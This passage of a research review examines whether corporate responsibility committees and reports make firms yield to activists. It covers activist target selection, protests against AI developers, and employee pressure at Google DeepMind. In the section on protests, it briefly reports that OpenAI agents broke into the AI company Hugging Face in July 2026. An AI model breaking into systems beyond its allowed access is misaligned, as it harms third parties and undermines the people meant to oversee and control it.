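Because the adopters' ratings stayed flat, it is also possible that their settlements changed little. The paper ends by describing activism and corporate responsibility as reinforcing each other, but its only test of responsibility found no rise. It does leave the study of real improvements in matters such as inequality to future research.

The test can't rule out improvement either. The paper doesn't report the estimates, so a modest gain could fall within the margin of error, and ratings may be slow to reflect changes in factories.

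David, Bloom and Hillman (2007) found in *Investor Activism, Managerial Responsiveness, and Corporate Social Performance* that managers were more likely to settle with shareholders who had power, legitimacy and urgent claims. But social performance tended to fall after proposals, whether or not the company settled, so a settlement is poor evidence that conduct will improve. They suggested that companies were spending resources on resisting activists that they might otherwise have spent on improving. Activists may also have picked companies that were already getting worse, which would produce the same pattern.

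Chu and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour of committees. Within a year of forming one, companies had more policies, training programmes and links between executive pay and social targets. Employee injuries were 5 to 8 per cent lower in each of the first three years. Carbon emissions were 8.8 per cent lower in the third year, with no clear difference before that. The delay is plausible, since a company can enforce safety rules in months but may need years to replace a boiler or a fleet of lorries.

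Chu and colleagues also got similar results when they matched adopters with firms in the same country and industry that never formed a committee. This comparison covered between 1,200 and 1,400 adopters, depending on the method, far more than the 44 committee pairs in the 2015 study. But it has the same weakness, because a new chief executive could introduce both the committee and the safety programme. The emissions and injury figures also come from the companies, and new committees were associated with changes in how companies reported.

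Their data cast some doubt on the idea that committees help by bringing in directors from charities and campaign groups. In the worldwide sample, committee members had about as much non-profit experience and social responsibility expertise as the rest of the board, and they were more likely to be company insiders. If committees do make firms more receptive, it is more likely because they give particular directors responsibility for the subject than because they bring in sympathetic outsiders.

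Committees are also less permanent than the 2015 study suggests. None of its 300 firms dropped a structure after adopting it, but Chu and colleagues found that companies dissolved about one committee in six, often once they considered the original problem resolved. The companies later brought back about a tenth of the dissolved committees.

### Decoupling in Britain

The most direct challenge to all of this is decoupling, where a company changes only its paperwork. *The Complementarity and Substitution Effects of CSR-Focused Governance Mechanisms on CSR Decoupling* (Abweny, Afrifa and Iqbal, 2024) studied decoupling among London-listed companies between 2007 and 2017. Its measure is a score for what a company discloses or claims about its social responsibility (24 indicators) minus a score for its internal policies the year before (21 indicators), with both scores on a common scale. A higher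 result means more claims relative to policies.

Companies with a board committee scored about 0.06 lower, or roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation. A separate responsibility report was associated with a drop of 0.02. The two seemed to work better together, since the report was associated with a drop of 0.05 at companies with a committee and 0.02 at those without one. This makes sense if a committee checks what goes into the report.

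However, the average company scored -0.28, so most firms already had more policies than claims. For them, a lower score means a wider gap. Abweny and colleagues report that committees reduce both underclaiming and overclaiming, but as they describe the measure, a negative coefficient among firms that score below zero would mean more underclaiming.

The larger problem is that the study compares companies' claims with their internal policies, such as those on worker safety, rather than with what the companies do. Writing such policies is one of the first things a new committee does, according to Chu and colleagues, and a committee that did nothing else would still lower its company's decoupling score. The British results suggest that committees do more than support bigger claims, but they don't show that anyone's working conditions improved.

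Other research mostly points the same way. *CSR Governance Committee and Carbon Emission Performance* (2025) cites several studies that link committees to better environmental performance and greater openness. These links are useful evidence, but adding more studies that compare firms that chose to set up a committee with firms that didn't does not remove the other differences between the two groups.

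### What compulsory structures could show

A law can require companies to adopt a responsibility structure whether or not they were already changing. The most useful kind for testing cause applies only above a certain size, because companies just above the threshold are otherwise nearly the same as those just below it. If the companies just above it began to concede more to activists than those just below, the structure would be the likely cause.

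India's Companies Act 2013 requires a board responsibility committee at companies with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, a turnover of at least 10 billion or a net profit of at least 50 million. A listed company's committee must have at least three directors, at least one of them independent. The law changed practice on a large scale. In the years Chu and colleagues studied, 68 per cent of the Indian observations had a committee, compared with 7 per cent of the American ones.

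Chu and colleagues found that compulsory committees in India and South Africa brought no significant improvement, which suggests that a mandate may not work by itself. But they compared those two countries with the rest of the world, not firms on either side of the threshold, and they acknowledge that something else about the two countries could explain the result. South Africa's law also leaves it unclear whether the committee has to be part of the board.

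In *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017) used the Indian thresholds and found that the law reduced the share prices of affected companies by about 4 per cent on average. This finding doesn't show whether those companies became more receptive to activists. The law is also an imperfect experiment because companies over the line must aim to spend 2 per cent of their profits on social projects, so any difference between the two groups could come from the spending rather than the committee.

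The European Union has done more to require responsibility reports than responsibility committees. From 2017 it required large listed companies and certain others with more than 500 employees to report on social and environmental matters. Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022), in *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate*, found that the companies covered expanded their responsibility activities, starting before the rule took effect. Companies that had previously done little changed the most. This is better evidence than a comparison of companies that reported voluntarily, because these companies did not choose to be covered.

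Chu and colleagues found more mixed results across countries. Mandatory reporting was associated with fewer injuries but higher carbon emissions. According to research they cite, the EU's reporting rule is one reason companies there formed committees, which would make it hard to separate the effect of reporting from that of having a committee. The EU does not require these committees. Its 2023 reporting standards call for companies to describe how the board oversees these matters, but do not specify how to organise that oversight.

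None of these studies measured whether companies gave in to activists more often, the subject of the 2015 study. A researcher could compare how companies close to the Indian or European threshold answered campaigners' demands before and after the law. Shareholder proposals on social issues are much rarer in India and Europe than in the United States, so the researcher would have to use letters, meetings and public campaigns.

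Even a clear result would not fully answer the question, because a committee required by law may be filled with whoever is available, while one formed during a boycott has a problem to solve. If compulsory committees had no effect on concessions, the 2015 finding could still hold for companies that formed their own under activist pressure.

### Can researchers still calculate the receptivity score?

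They can for the 2025 and 2026 seasons, but the 2026 scores aren't comparable to earlier ones. Groups that coordinate filers can still count the proposals that companies received and settled, and companies' notices to the SEC show which proposals they left out.

But the SEC has made it much easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals. In February 2025 its staff withdrew guidance that had made it harder to exclude proposals on major social issues. That November they announced they would stop answering most exclusion requests for the coming season, and they ended the procedure the following August.

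Easier exclusion can change a company's score even when its attitude hasn't changed. A firm that receives four proposals, settles one, allows votes on two and tries to exclude one scores 0. If exclusion becomes so easy that the firm also excludes the two it would have put to a vote, its score drops to -0.375. That change is larger than the effect in the 2015 study.

Settlements also become harder to interpret. An activist who expects a proposal to be excluded may withdraw it in return for a phone call, and the score would count that as a full concession.

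Comparing firms within the same season would remove some of the distortion, provided companies with and without committees responded to the new rules in the same way. Companies can now leave out proposals more freely, so the 2026 season could also show whether those with committees do so less often. But investors filed only 216 social and environmental proposals that season, spread over many companies, so only a large difference would be detectable.

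If the SEC abolishes the shareholder proposal rule, the official notices will end too. Any companies that still accepted proposals would probably be too few and too unusual to represent the Fortune 500.

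## Do these structures attract more activist targeting?

Companies with a responsibility committee or report face more activist challenges than other large companies. But activism also pushes firms to adopt these structures, and big, well-known firms tend both to have them and to attract critics. Researchers do not seem to have shown that setting up a committee leads to more campaigns against a company. There is somewhat better evidence that publicising good deeds attracts boycotts. Protesters against AI developers seem to choose companies mainly because they are prominent.

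### Easy targets and useful enemies

Activist groups with small budgets can't campaign against every company they dislike. One theory is that they target firms that have given in before, because those firms will probably settle again quickly. A rival theory is that they target firms known for refusing, because stubborn companies make people angry enough to join a campaign.

In *Taking Aim*, McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argued that both theories are right. They predicted a U-shaped pattern, with activists most often targeting the firms with the most receptive and the most resistant records and mostly leaving those in between alone. They tested this with data on 300 large firms over fifteen years. The idea makes sense because a firm that lets every proposal go to a vote doesn't offer activists a settlement or give them an opponent to campaign against.

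A record of conceding is only one reason to target a company, though. Activists might also choose a company because it has a committee they can negotiate with or a report they can quote, or because it boasts about its conduct and the public will be more shocked when it misbehaves. A mining company could settle every proposal without having a committee, and a clothing brand could advertise its ethics while fighting every proposal it receives. In the 2015 data, receptivity had almost no correlation with having a committee or a report, so activists' response to receptivity is weak evidence of how they respond to committees and reports.

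### Resistant firms received the most challenges

The 2015 study sorted its yearly observations by receptivity score, and the averages roughly fit the U-shape.

| Receptivity score | Observations | Boycotts a year | Social proposals a year | On Fortune's "most admired" list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below zero (resistant) | 304 | 0.22 | 1.46 | 67% |
| Zero (neutral) | 3,654 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 45% |
| Above zero (receptive) | 1,130 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 65% |

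At these rates, a resistant firm would face a boycott every four or five years, a receptive firm every twelve or thirteen, and a neutral firm about every thirty-three. Resistant firms made up only 6 per cent of the observations but received about a fifth of the proposals. The U is lopsided because receptive firms faced more activism than neutral ones, but resistant firms faced more than twice as much as receptive ones.

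These averages don't show that activists were choosing firms by their record, because the groups also differ in size and media attention. McDonnell and colleagues report that resistant firms were the largest and got the most media attention, followed by receptive firms and then neutral ones. If the study used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical resistant firm had about three times as many employees as the typical neutral firm, and the typical receptive firm had a little over twice as many. A campaign against a large, famous company reaches more people, regardless of how the company handled the previous year's proposals.

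The group definitions also help produce a U-shape. The three groups cover 5,088 of the roughly 5,100 observations, so the neutral group presumably includes the firms that had never received a proposal, which are there because activists had not targeted them.

Chance has a similar effect. Suppose every firm settles a quarter of its proposals, challenges a tenth and lets the rest go to a vote. A firm with one proposal then has a 65 per cent chance of scoring zero, but a firm with five has only about a 27 per cent chance. Firms that receive many proposals would therefore tend to leave the neutral group even if activists ignored their records.

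A company's resistance could also be a result of targeting rather than a cause, since a company that activists have challenged for years may become hostile. A fairer test would take firms of similar size that had all received at least one proposal, and compare how many challenges followed for those that settled and those that fought it.

### Do committees and reports bring more campaigns?

In the 2015 data, having a committee and having a report each had a correlation of 0.25 with the number of social proposals a firm received. The correlations with boycotts were weaker, at 0.12 for committees and 0.10 for reports. Receptivity had no correlation with proposals at all. (That doesn't count against the U-shape, because a correlation only measures how well a straight line fits.)

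Size explains part of the link, since larger firms were more likely to have a committee and received more proposals. A rough calculation from the published correlations suggests that adjusting for the number of employees would reduce the figure for committees from 0.25 to about 0.18. So firms with committees seem to attract more proposals than firms of similar size without them.

But the remaining link could exist because activism leads firms to form committees, as McDonnell and colleagues argue. They could have tested whether committees also lead to activism by comparing the number of challenges before and after adoption in their 121 matched pairs. They used challenges only as a control variable when they analyzed those pairs, so the question is still open, although the data to answer it probably exist.

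Such a test could find either more targeting or less. A report could make the next campaign easier to run, while a committee could prevent campaigns. Samsung, for example, described its committee as a way to build relationships with stakeholders "through open dialogues and collaboration." If that works, a company with a committee could hear from more critics in private and still face fewer boycotts and proposals. Counting only public challenges would then make the committee look like a deterrent, even though critics were still approaching the company privately.

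The 2015 study suggests in a footnote that openness may have attracted more activism. Its speculative explanation for the rise in exclusions reported in 2008 is that receptive companies became stricter again after a surge of proposals. This would matter for whether activism discourages companies from being open in the first place, but the study doesn't test it.

### Companies that claim to be responsible

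In *Good Firms, Good Targets*, a study of boycotts, King and McDonnell (2015) found that firms that worked to build a reputable, socially responsible image were more likely to become targets. They suggest that a responsible image raises expectations, which makes bad behaviour more noticeable and more damaging. They also suggest that activists want publicity and get more of it by targeting a well-regarded company.

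According to Sharon Gilad's 2013 review of an earlier draft in the online journal Jotwell, the researchers counted a company's announcements about its social responsibility in the six months before a boycott and looked at its general reputation separately. Both predicted boycotts. Gilad was not surprised by the result for reputation, because reputation mainly reflects commercial success and activists already prefer to target visible firms. She found the result for announcements more troubling, unless activists were targeting companies whose announcements didn't match their behaviour.

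Companies may also make these announcements because they expect a boycott. Boycotts rarely come without warning, and a company that has received angry letters for months may start publicising its good deeds to try to head one off. The announcements would then come before the boycott without causing it. Six months is short enough for this to be a real concern.

Shareholder activists may behave similarly. Acharya, Gras and Krause, in *No good deed goes unpunished*, studied 841 companies from the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, and found that a company faced more socially oriented shareholder activism as its social performance improved. The relationship was stronger at larger companies. They conclude that this kind of activism resembles a social movement more than an effort by investors to discipline a badly run business.

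This result concerns a company's social performance, while King and McDonnell measured its announcements and reputation. It also seems to conflict with the 2015 data, in which firms with better responsibility ratings received very slightly fewer proposals (a correlation of -0.08) and the three receptivity groups had similar ratings. Both results could be true, because activists might target a company more as it improves even if highly rated companies don't face more activism than others overall.

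Theory doesn't settle whether these structures attract more targeting. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition*, a book chapter that models an activist choosing between two firms, predicts that an activist choosing between industries will target the firm with the weaker reputation or the one more sensitive to reputational damage. The prediction about weaker reputations seems to conflict with the boycott results, but the one about sensitivity fits them well, because a company that has spent heavily on a responsible image has more to lose. The chapter uses the same logic to explain why activists often target a well-known consumer brand when one of its suppliers is causing the harm. The campaign against Nike over factories it didn't own is one example.

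Different activists may also want different things from a target, and an average across all activists would hide that difference. *Through the mud or in the boardroom* points out that researchers knew much more about how social movement organisations choose companies than about how religious groups and activist investors do. Church investors who have filed proposals for decades may value a company that answers their letters, while a new campaign group may get more from one that ignores them.

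### Publicity or influence

*NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2024) looks at a related choice, when to campaign. It covers about 2,500 campaigns by non-governmental organisations (NGOs) against US firms. A campaign was five to six times as likely to start in the week of a company's annual meeting as in another week, even though most shareholders have already voted by then.

Campaigns at the annual meeting brought news coverage, online searches and donations, but had little effect on that year's shareholder proposals. Campaigns in the months before the meeting increased support for environmental and social proposals, and the companies' environmental and social scores improved afterwards. Younger activist groups mostly campaigned at the meeting, and groups tended to start earlier in the year as they became better known.

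The researchers explain this with a model in which a group wins more votes the more the public is aware of its issue and the more investors believe it can keep up the pressure (its credibility). Public awareness fades without fresh publicity. An unknown group can't sway many votes, so it does better to seek publicity at the meeting. Once enough investors know and trust it, it gains more in influence by campaigning early than it loses in publicity.

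To test whether timing caused the difference, they used the Fashion Transparency Index, which comes out around the anniversary of the Rana Plaza factory disaster. Because the anniversary sets the publication date, how close it falls to a company's annual meeting is largely a matter of chance. The results were similar to those for campaigns in general.

Fioretti and colleagues studied when groups campaign, but they also found that the observable characteristics of targets didn't change systematically as groups gained experience. Groups seem to have changed their tactics while targeting much the same kinds of company, even though one might expect a group seeking publicity to pick a famous, stubborn company and a group seeking influence to pick one that tends to settle. They may still have paid more attention to traits the data didn't capture.

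The study also found that a campaign at one annual meeting made a related shareholder proposal more likely at the next. One challenge can therefore lead to another whether or not the company sets up a committee in between. Researchers who only counted challenges after a company set up a committee could mistake this for an effect of the committee.

### Which AI developers do protesters choose?

Nobody seems to keep a systematic count of protests against AI developers. News reports give some idea of the pattern, but they are more likely to cover large protests and famous companies.

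In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Leaders of both companies had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI, so the strikers may have thought them open to persuasion. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also spoken publicly about these dangers.

Most of the protests reported in 2026 included OpenAI among their targets. In February, more than 300 people marched from its London office to those of Google and Meta, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. They wanted the chief executives of leading AI companies to publicly support a pause. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reported that hundreds of people met outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in July and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.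 *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026) reported that demonstrators dressed as "AI agents" entered the lobby of the company's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, in August, carrying balloons and singing "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI".

On 17 September, protesters marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to San Francisco's City Hall. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) put the turnout at "dozens", while Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen that morning. The following month, activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide protest (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026).

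*«Stop The AI Race»* (enikos.gr) reports that about 150 people gathered there again on the Saturday before the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that AI researchers and local people protested at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading.

OpenAI was a target in six of these seven protests, Anthropic in three, Google in two and Meta in one. Seven protests are far too few to support any estimate, and several had the same organisers. Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind in 2025, helped organise the September march and the November rally at OpenAI.

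Some groups have targeted companies further along the supply chain. Members of Pull The Plug, a British group that favours direct action, disrupted a London dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was speaking, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a republished news report. They shouted about Nvidia and the data analytics company Palantir, and hundreds of people rallied outside Palantir's London headquarters.

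### Why does OpenAI come up so often?

Prominence is the most likely explanation. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the best-known AI product, so passers-by and reporters can easily understand a protest outside its office. The timing of the protests also suggests that organisers want attention. The September march coincided with Dreamforce, a technology conference that brought about 43,000 people to San Francisco and whose speakers included Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Protesting at Anthropic on the day of its stock market debut is like campaigning during a company's annual meeting, when reporters are already watching.

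Location helps explain which companies protesters visit next. A march can easily reach several offices in San Francisco or around King's Cross in London, and in September Anthropic's office was beside the conference. But it doesn't explain why marches so often start at OpenAI. In August, the campaign's stop in the Seattle area was at OpenAI's office, although Elon Musk's xAI had also moved into Bellevue.

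Capability is harder to separate from prominence, because the companies with the most advanced models are also among the most famous. Protesters are worried about what these models can do, and the August protest seems to refer to the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. But that incident can't be why activists first singled out OpenAI, because the February and July marches both started at its offices before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, a date given in OpenAI's incident report.

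Alarming news about AI seems to attract volunteers to campaign groups. Weekly volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI, a confederation of such groups in 17 countries, doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face incident, Formosa Deportiva reports. They reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic, warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Although the biggest jump followed a former Anthropic employee's warning, the October rally in San Francisco was at OpenAI.

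There is little sign that protesters choose the developer most likely to give in. In February they asked for something a chief executive could grant with a public statement. By November they wanted the United States and China to sign a treaty banning superintelligence, which no company can deliver. One protester, a former software engineer, told the news agency AFP that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead. To someone who believes this, a company's record of conceding hardly matters, and protesting at its headquarters is mainly a way to get public attention.

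*Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* doesn't give a clear prediction for AI either. Its model predicts that when companies in the same industry sell distinct products, activists will tend to target the one more inclined to regulate itself. When the products are close to interchangeable, it predicts that activists will tend to target the one less inclined to do so. It is debatable whether ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are distinct products in this sense.

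Safety structures also can't explain the choice of target, at least among the largest developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks. Anthropic has made safety a larger part of its public image than most of its rivals have, so it should attract more protests, based on the boycott research. The 2025 hunger strike and the protest at its stock market debut fit that expectation, but OpenAI has appeared in twice as many of the 2026 reports as Anthropic.

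The September protesters also called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs and push for internationally agreed limits, a demand that didn't depend on management.

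## How do employees use formal structures to strengthen outside pressure?

Responsibility structures give employees a recognised way to raise issues internally, and outside pressure makes those issues harder for managers to ignore. Research on climate and gay rights activism supports parts of this account, but no study appears to have traced how an outside campaign led to a concession through an employee's efforts. The evidence from AI developers is weaker. Google employees won their biggest victory before the company had any AI principles they could cite, and Google later deleted the pledge they had won.

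### How the mechanism is supposed to work

Suppose an employee in a clothing company's purchasing department learns that a supplier locks its fire exits. If the company has no responsibility structures, she can tell her manager, who may have a delivery deadline and little reason to act. She has more options if there is a code of conduct, an officer who enforces it and a board committee that meets every quarter. She can point out that locked exits break the code, so she is only asking the company to follow its own rules. The officer has a mandate to investigate her complaint and can ask for the supplier's audit records. He can also put the matter on the committee's agenda, so the directors have to discuss it.

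The directors can still note the problem and do nothing. But if a campaign group is already writing to the company about factory fires, the directors know that after a fire people would ask what they had been told, and the minutes would show it. The officer can also use the group's letters to argue for more inspections.

A company's public statements can be useful to employees even when managers refuse to act. *Advancing Reform* (Schifeling and Soderstrom, 2022) describes research by Buchter on LGBTQ activism, in which outside organisations gave employees specific practices to propose. Because the company had already said it supported equality, employees were able to challenge that claim when managers rejected the proposals or colleagues responded with bigotry.

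Producing a responsibility report may also change who works at a company. Brayden King, one of the researchers behind the 2015 study, explained in Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) that these reports often run to 200 or 300 pages and need expertise the company didn't have before. It therefore has to hire specialists, and "in many cases they're bringing in former activists." He added that the work creates internal champions who want the company to do things properly. By 2009 about 26 per cent of the firms in the study were publishing a report, up from almost none in 1993, so reporting could have brought in many people. However, the study has no data on whom the firms hired, and any former activists among them might have pressed for change from the inside or only helped to write the reports.

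### Tempered radicals and employee groups

Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully's *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995) describes employees who are committed both to their organisation and to a cause at odds with its culture. These "tempered radicals" often aim for small wins, partly because a modest request shows them who their allies are and how much resistance a larger one would meet.

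Nicole Raeburn's *Changing Corporate America from Inside Out* (2004), the best-known study of such employees winning a concrete policy change, examines how large US companies came to offer benefits, such as health insurance, to the partners of gay and lesbian staff. Most early adopters did so after employees formed a network inside the company and pressed for the change. Later adopters had another reason to act, since their competitors already offered the benefits.

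Employees may have found it easier to organise at companies that were already sympathetic, though. Briscoe and colleagues studied the formation of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender employee groups at major companies between 1985 and 2004, when people generally thought it risky to join one. Using political donations to measure chief executives' politics, they found that employees were more likely to form a group under a liberal chief executive. The link was stronger when the chief executive had more power, the workforce was more conservative or the movement was still young.

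That pattern fits the idea that employees use the chief executive's politics to predict whether the company will punish them, especially when they can't count on their colleagues. But the pattern also makes the groups' influence harder to judge, because a liberal chief executive might both encourage employees to form a group and be more willing to grant its requests.

### Students who worked for both sides

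Schifeling and Soderstrom studied Climate Corps, a programme run by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a US campaign group that works with companies. The programme sends graduate students to spend ten weeks on energy projects at companies, public agencies and other organisations. The researchers call these students "embedded activists" because they work inside the host organisation but can draw on EDF's advice, tools and contacts.

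The 2016 programme placed 126 students at 99 organisations, 66 of which were companies. The researchers counted the ideas each student added by comparing the host's original project plan with the final report, which the host had to approve for publication. Students added an average of 2.6 ideas, such as lighting upgrades or training for suppliers, and 8 per cent added none.

They then searched data on 80 students for combinations of conditions associated with adding several ideas. The conditions were how much energy work the host had already done, whether it had taken students before, how detailed its plan was, how large it was and how much the student relied on EDF. The successful combinations included help from EDF when the host had either a well-established approach or very little to build on. Between these extremes, successful students relied mainly on advice from people inside the host.

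Outside help served different purposes in the two settings. One student, whom the researchers call Clara, joined a large company that already had a target for its suppliers' social responsibility scores. Through EDF, she reached someone who managed a supplier code at another company, and she used what she learned to help three suppliers raise their scores enough to count towards the target. Another student, whom they call Steven, went to a health care provider whose website didn't mention sustainability. He arranged a call between his managers and a respected figure at a similar organisation who had already replaced its lighting. His own manager became supportive after the call.

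A published goal gives employees something to quote, but it also makes it harder for them to argue for a different one. An EDF manager recalled a student who thought a city had chosen the wrong carbon target and wasn't sure whether to say so. A safety team at an AI developer would face the same difficulty if it believed the company's safety framework tested for the wrong dangers.

The study doesn't show what happens when activists target a company, because every host had volunteered. It also counts ideas rather than cuts in emissions. In a survey 15 months later, 93 per cent of the 68 hosts that replied said they had used at least some of their student's recommendations. Another 31 hosts did not reply, and hosts that had ignored the advice may have been less likely to do so.

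### Google's weapons pledge

Google has the longest record of AI employees citing a company document to support their demands. In 2018 its staff learned that it was working on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and adopt a policy against building warfare technology. Some resigned. In June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and within days it published its AI Principles, which included a commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google left the project in 2019, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

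The employees achieved this without any AI principles to appeal to. They had skills the company needed, and the press was paying attention. Maven therefore supports the first half of the 2015 argument, that pressure leads companies to adopt structures, but it isn't evidence that a structure helped the employees win.

The first test of the principles came that August, when about 1,400 employees protested against Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China. They wrote that the principles were clearly not enough, since the project had gone ahead with them in place. Google eventually dropped Dragonfly, and its privacy team, a structure older than the principles, seems to have played a part. The Intercept reported in December 2018 that Google had shut down a data system the project relied on after members of the privacy team complained that colleagues had kept the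 system secret from them. Because the team's job included reviewing such work, its members could object to a specific breach of procedure.

Employees later cited the principles to oppose military work too. In 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter arguing that military contracts went against the principles. One signatory told Time that the leadership had given no meaningful response. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons commitment from its website, as Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports.

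In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The agreement reportedly rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no right to veto particular uses, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. More than 600 employees signed an open letter opposing the deal.

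Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, tried to stop the deal from inside the company. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes writing a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts and lobbying Jeff Dean, the laboratory's chief scientist, over lunch. He then messaged Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, who told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff. By Turner's account, they did nothing with it before Google signed. He also points out that Hassabis and Dean had personally pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

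Turner warns that readers can't verify how he characterises other people, so his essay is best read as one side of the story. Still, it shows where the mechanism can fail. He had a detailed proposal and could reach the chief executive, but he couldn't make anyone decide on it by a set date, and the company text that might have supported him was gone. In Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, he argues that employees who stay to steer the company should ask what influence they have had, since the deal included no concessions to internal critics.

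### Can a union restore the pledge?

DeepMind employees in London are trying to form a union, which would give them a structure that management couldn't abolish on its own. In the spring of 2026, 98 per cent of Communication Workers Union members at the laboratory voted to seek recognition. Their demands include an end to the US and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI, the return of the 2018 commitment, an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

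DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the British conciliation service, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*. The talks produced no agreement. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. A union official told WIRED that management had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise." The company said it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith.

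*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December the organisers expected a vote soon. But employees told Steinhorn DeepMind's legal position is that a union may negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts or technologies its members work on. If that is correct, the employees could win the vote and still have no formal say over military work.

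Employees have made more progress on a narrower issue, the contract clauses that restrict what they can say about the company. In October, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had resigned over the company's military contracts. She also made public an employment contract that bars researchers from ever sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. In November, some of her former colleagues objected to clauses that could silence them after they left, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). Steinhorn writes that the company is now looking to amend existing contracts, although she relies on Liguori and the union's supporters for much of her account. If the company does amend them, it will have made a real concession after publicity from a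 former employee.

Google's recent agreement with a different union, Prospect, is weaker evidence of receptivity. Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* notes that Google agreed in November to let Prospect speak to its UK staff, only days after new rules had strengthened unions' access to workplaces.

### What responsible-AI staff can and can't do

Most employees who work on these issues never write a public essay, so interviews give a better idea of their ordinary work. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners and found that companies often dealt with problems only after they occurred, and that the threat of disastrous media coverage was one of the main things that got them to act. This supports the idea that outside pressure strengthens insiders, because a responsible-AI employee can cite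 the last scandal when asking for time to test a product.

Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023) were more pessimistic in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Their interviewees were responsible for bringing ethics into product development, but struggled to get attention in companies organised around launch dates. Their work was hard to express in the numbers that managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from colleagues who trusted them and knew the products. The researchers concluded that policies, practices and outcomes were decoupled, and that employees who raised concerns took considerable personal risks, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

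So a mandate alone may not give employees much influence. These employees had the right job titles, but no scheduled checkpoint where product teams had to satisfy them before launch. Both studies came out before AI developers began publishing safety frameworks in late 2023, and a framework that requires certain tests before a release could give today's safety staff a stronger position. No comparable interview studies seem to show whether it does.

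### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, because they thought it too risky for any company or country to do so alone, but they did not call for a slowdown.

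The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. About half came from Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relays a count made on the day of publication that found 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8 per cent of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9 per cent). The percentages are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn.

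Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*), and Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

The endorsements can hardly be called concessions. Anthropic had already said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, and its own chief executive had signed the letter. OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future" and offered to contribute to government-led work. Because the employees had asked the government to act, their employers could agree without changing anything they were doing.

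The signatories included safety staff such as Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind; Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk; and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. But so many signatories worked in other areas, or listed no team, that it is impossible to tell whether safety staff were more likely to sign than their colleagues.

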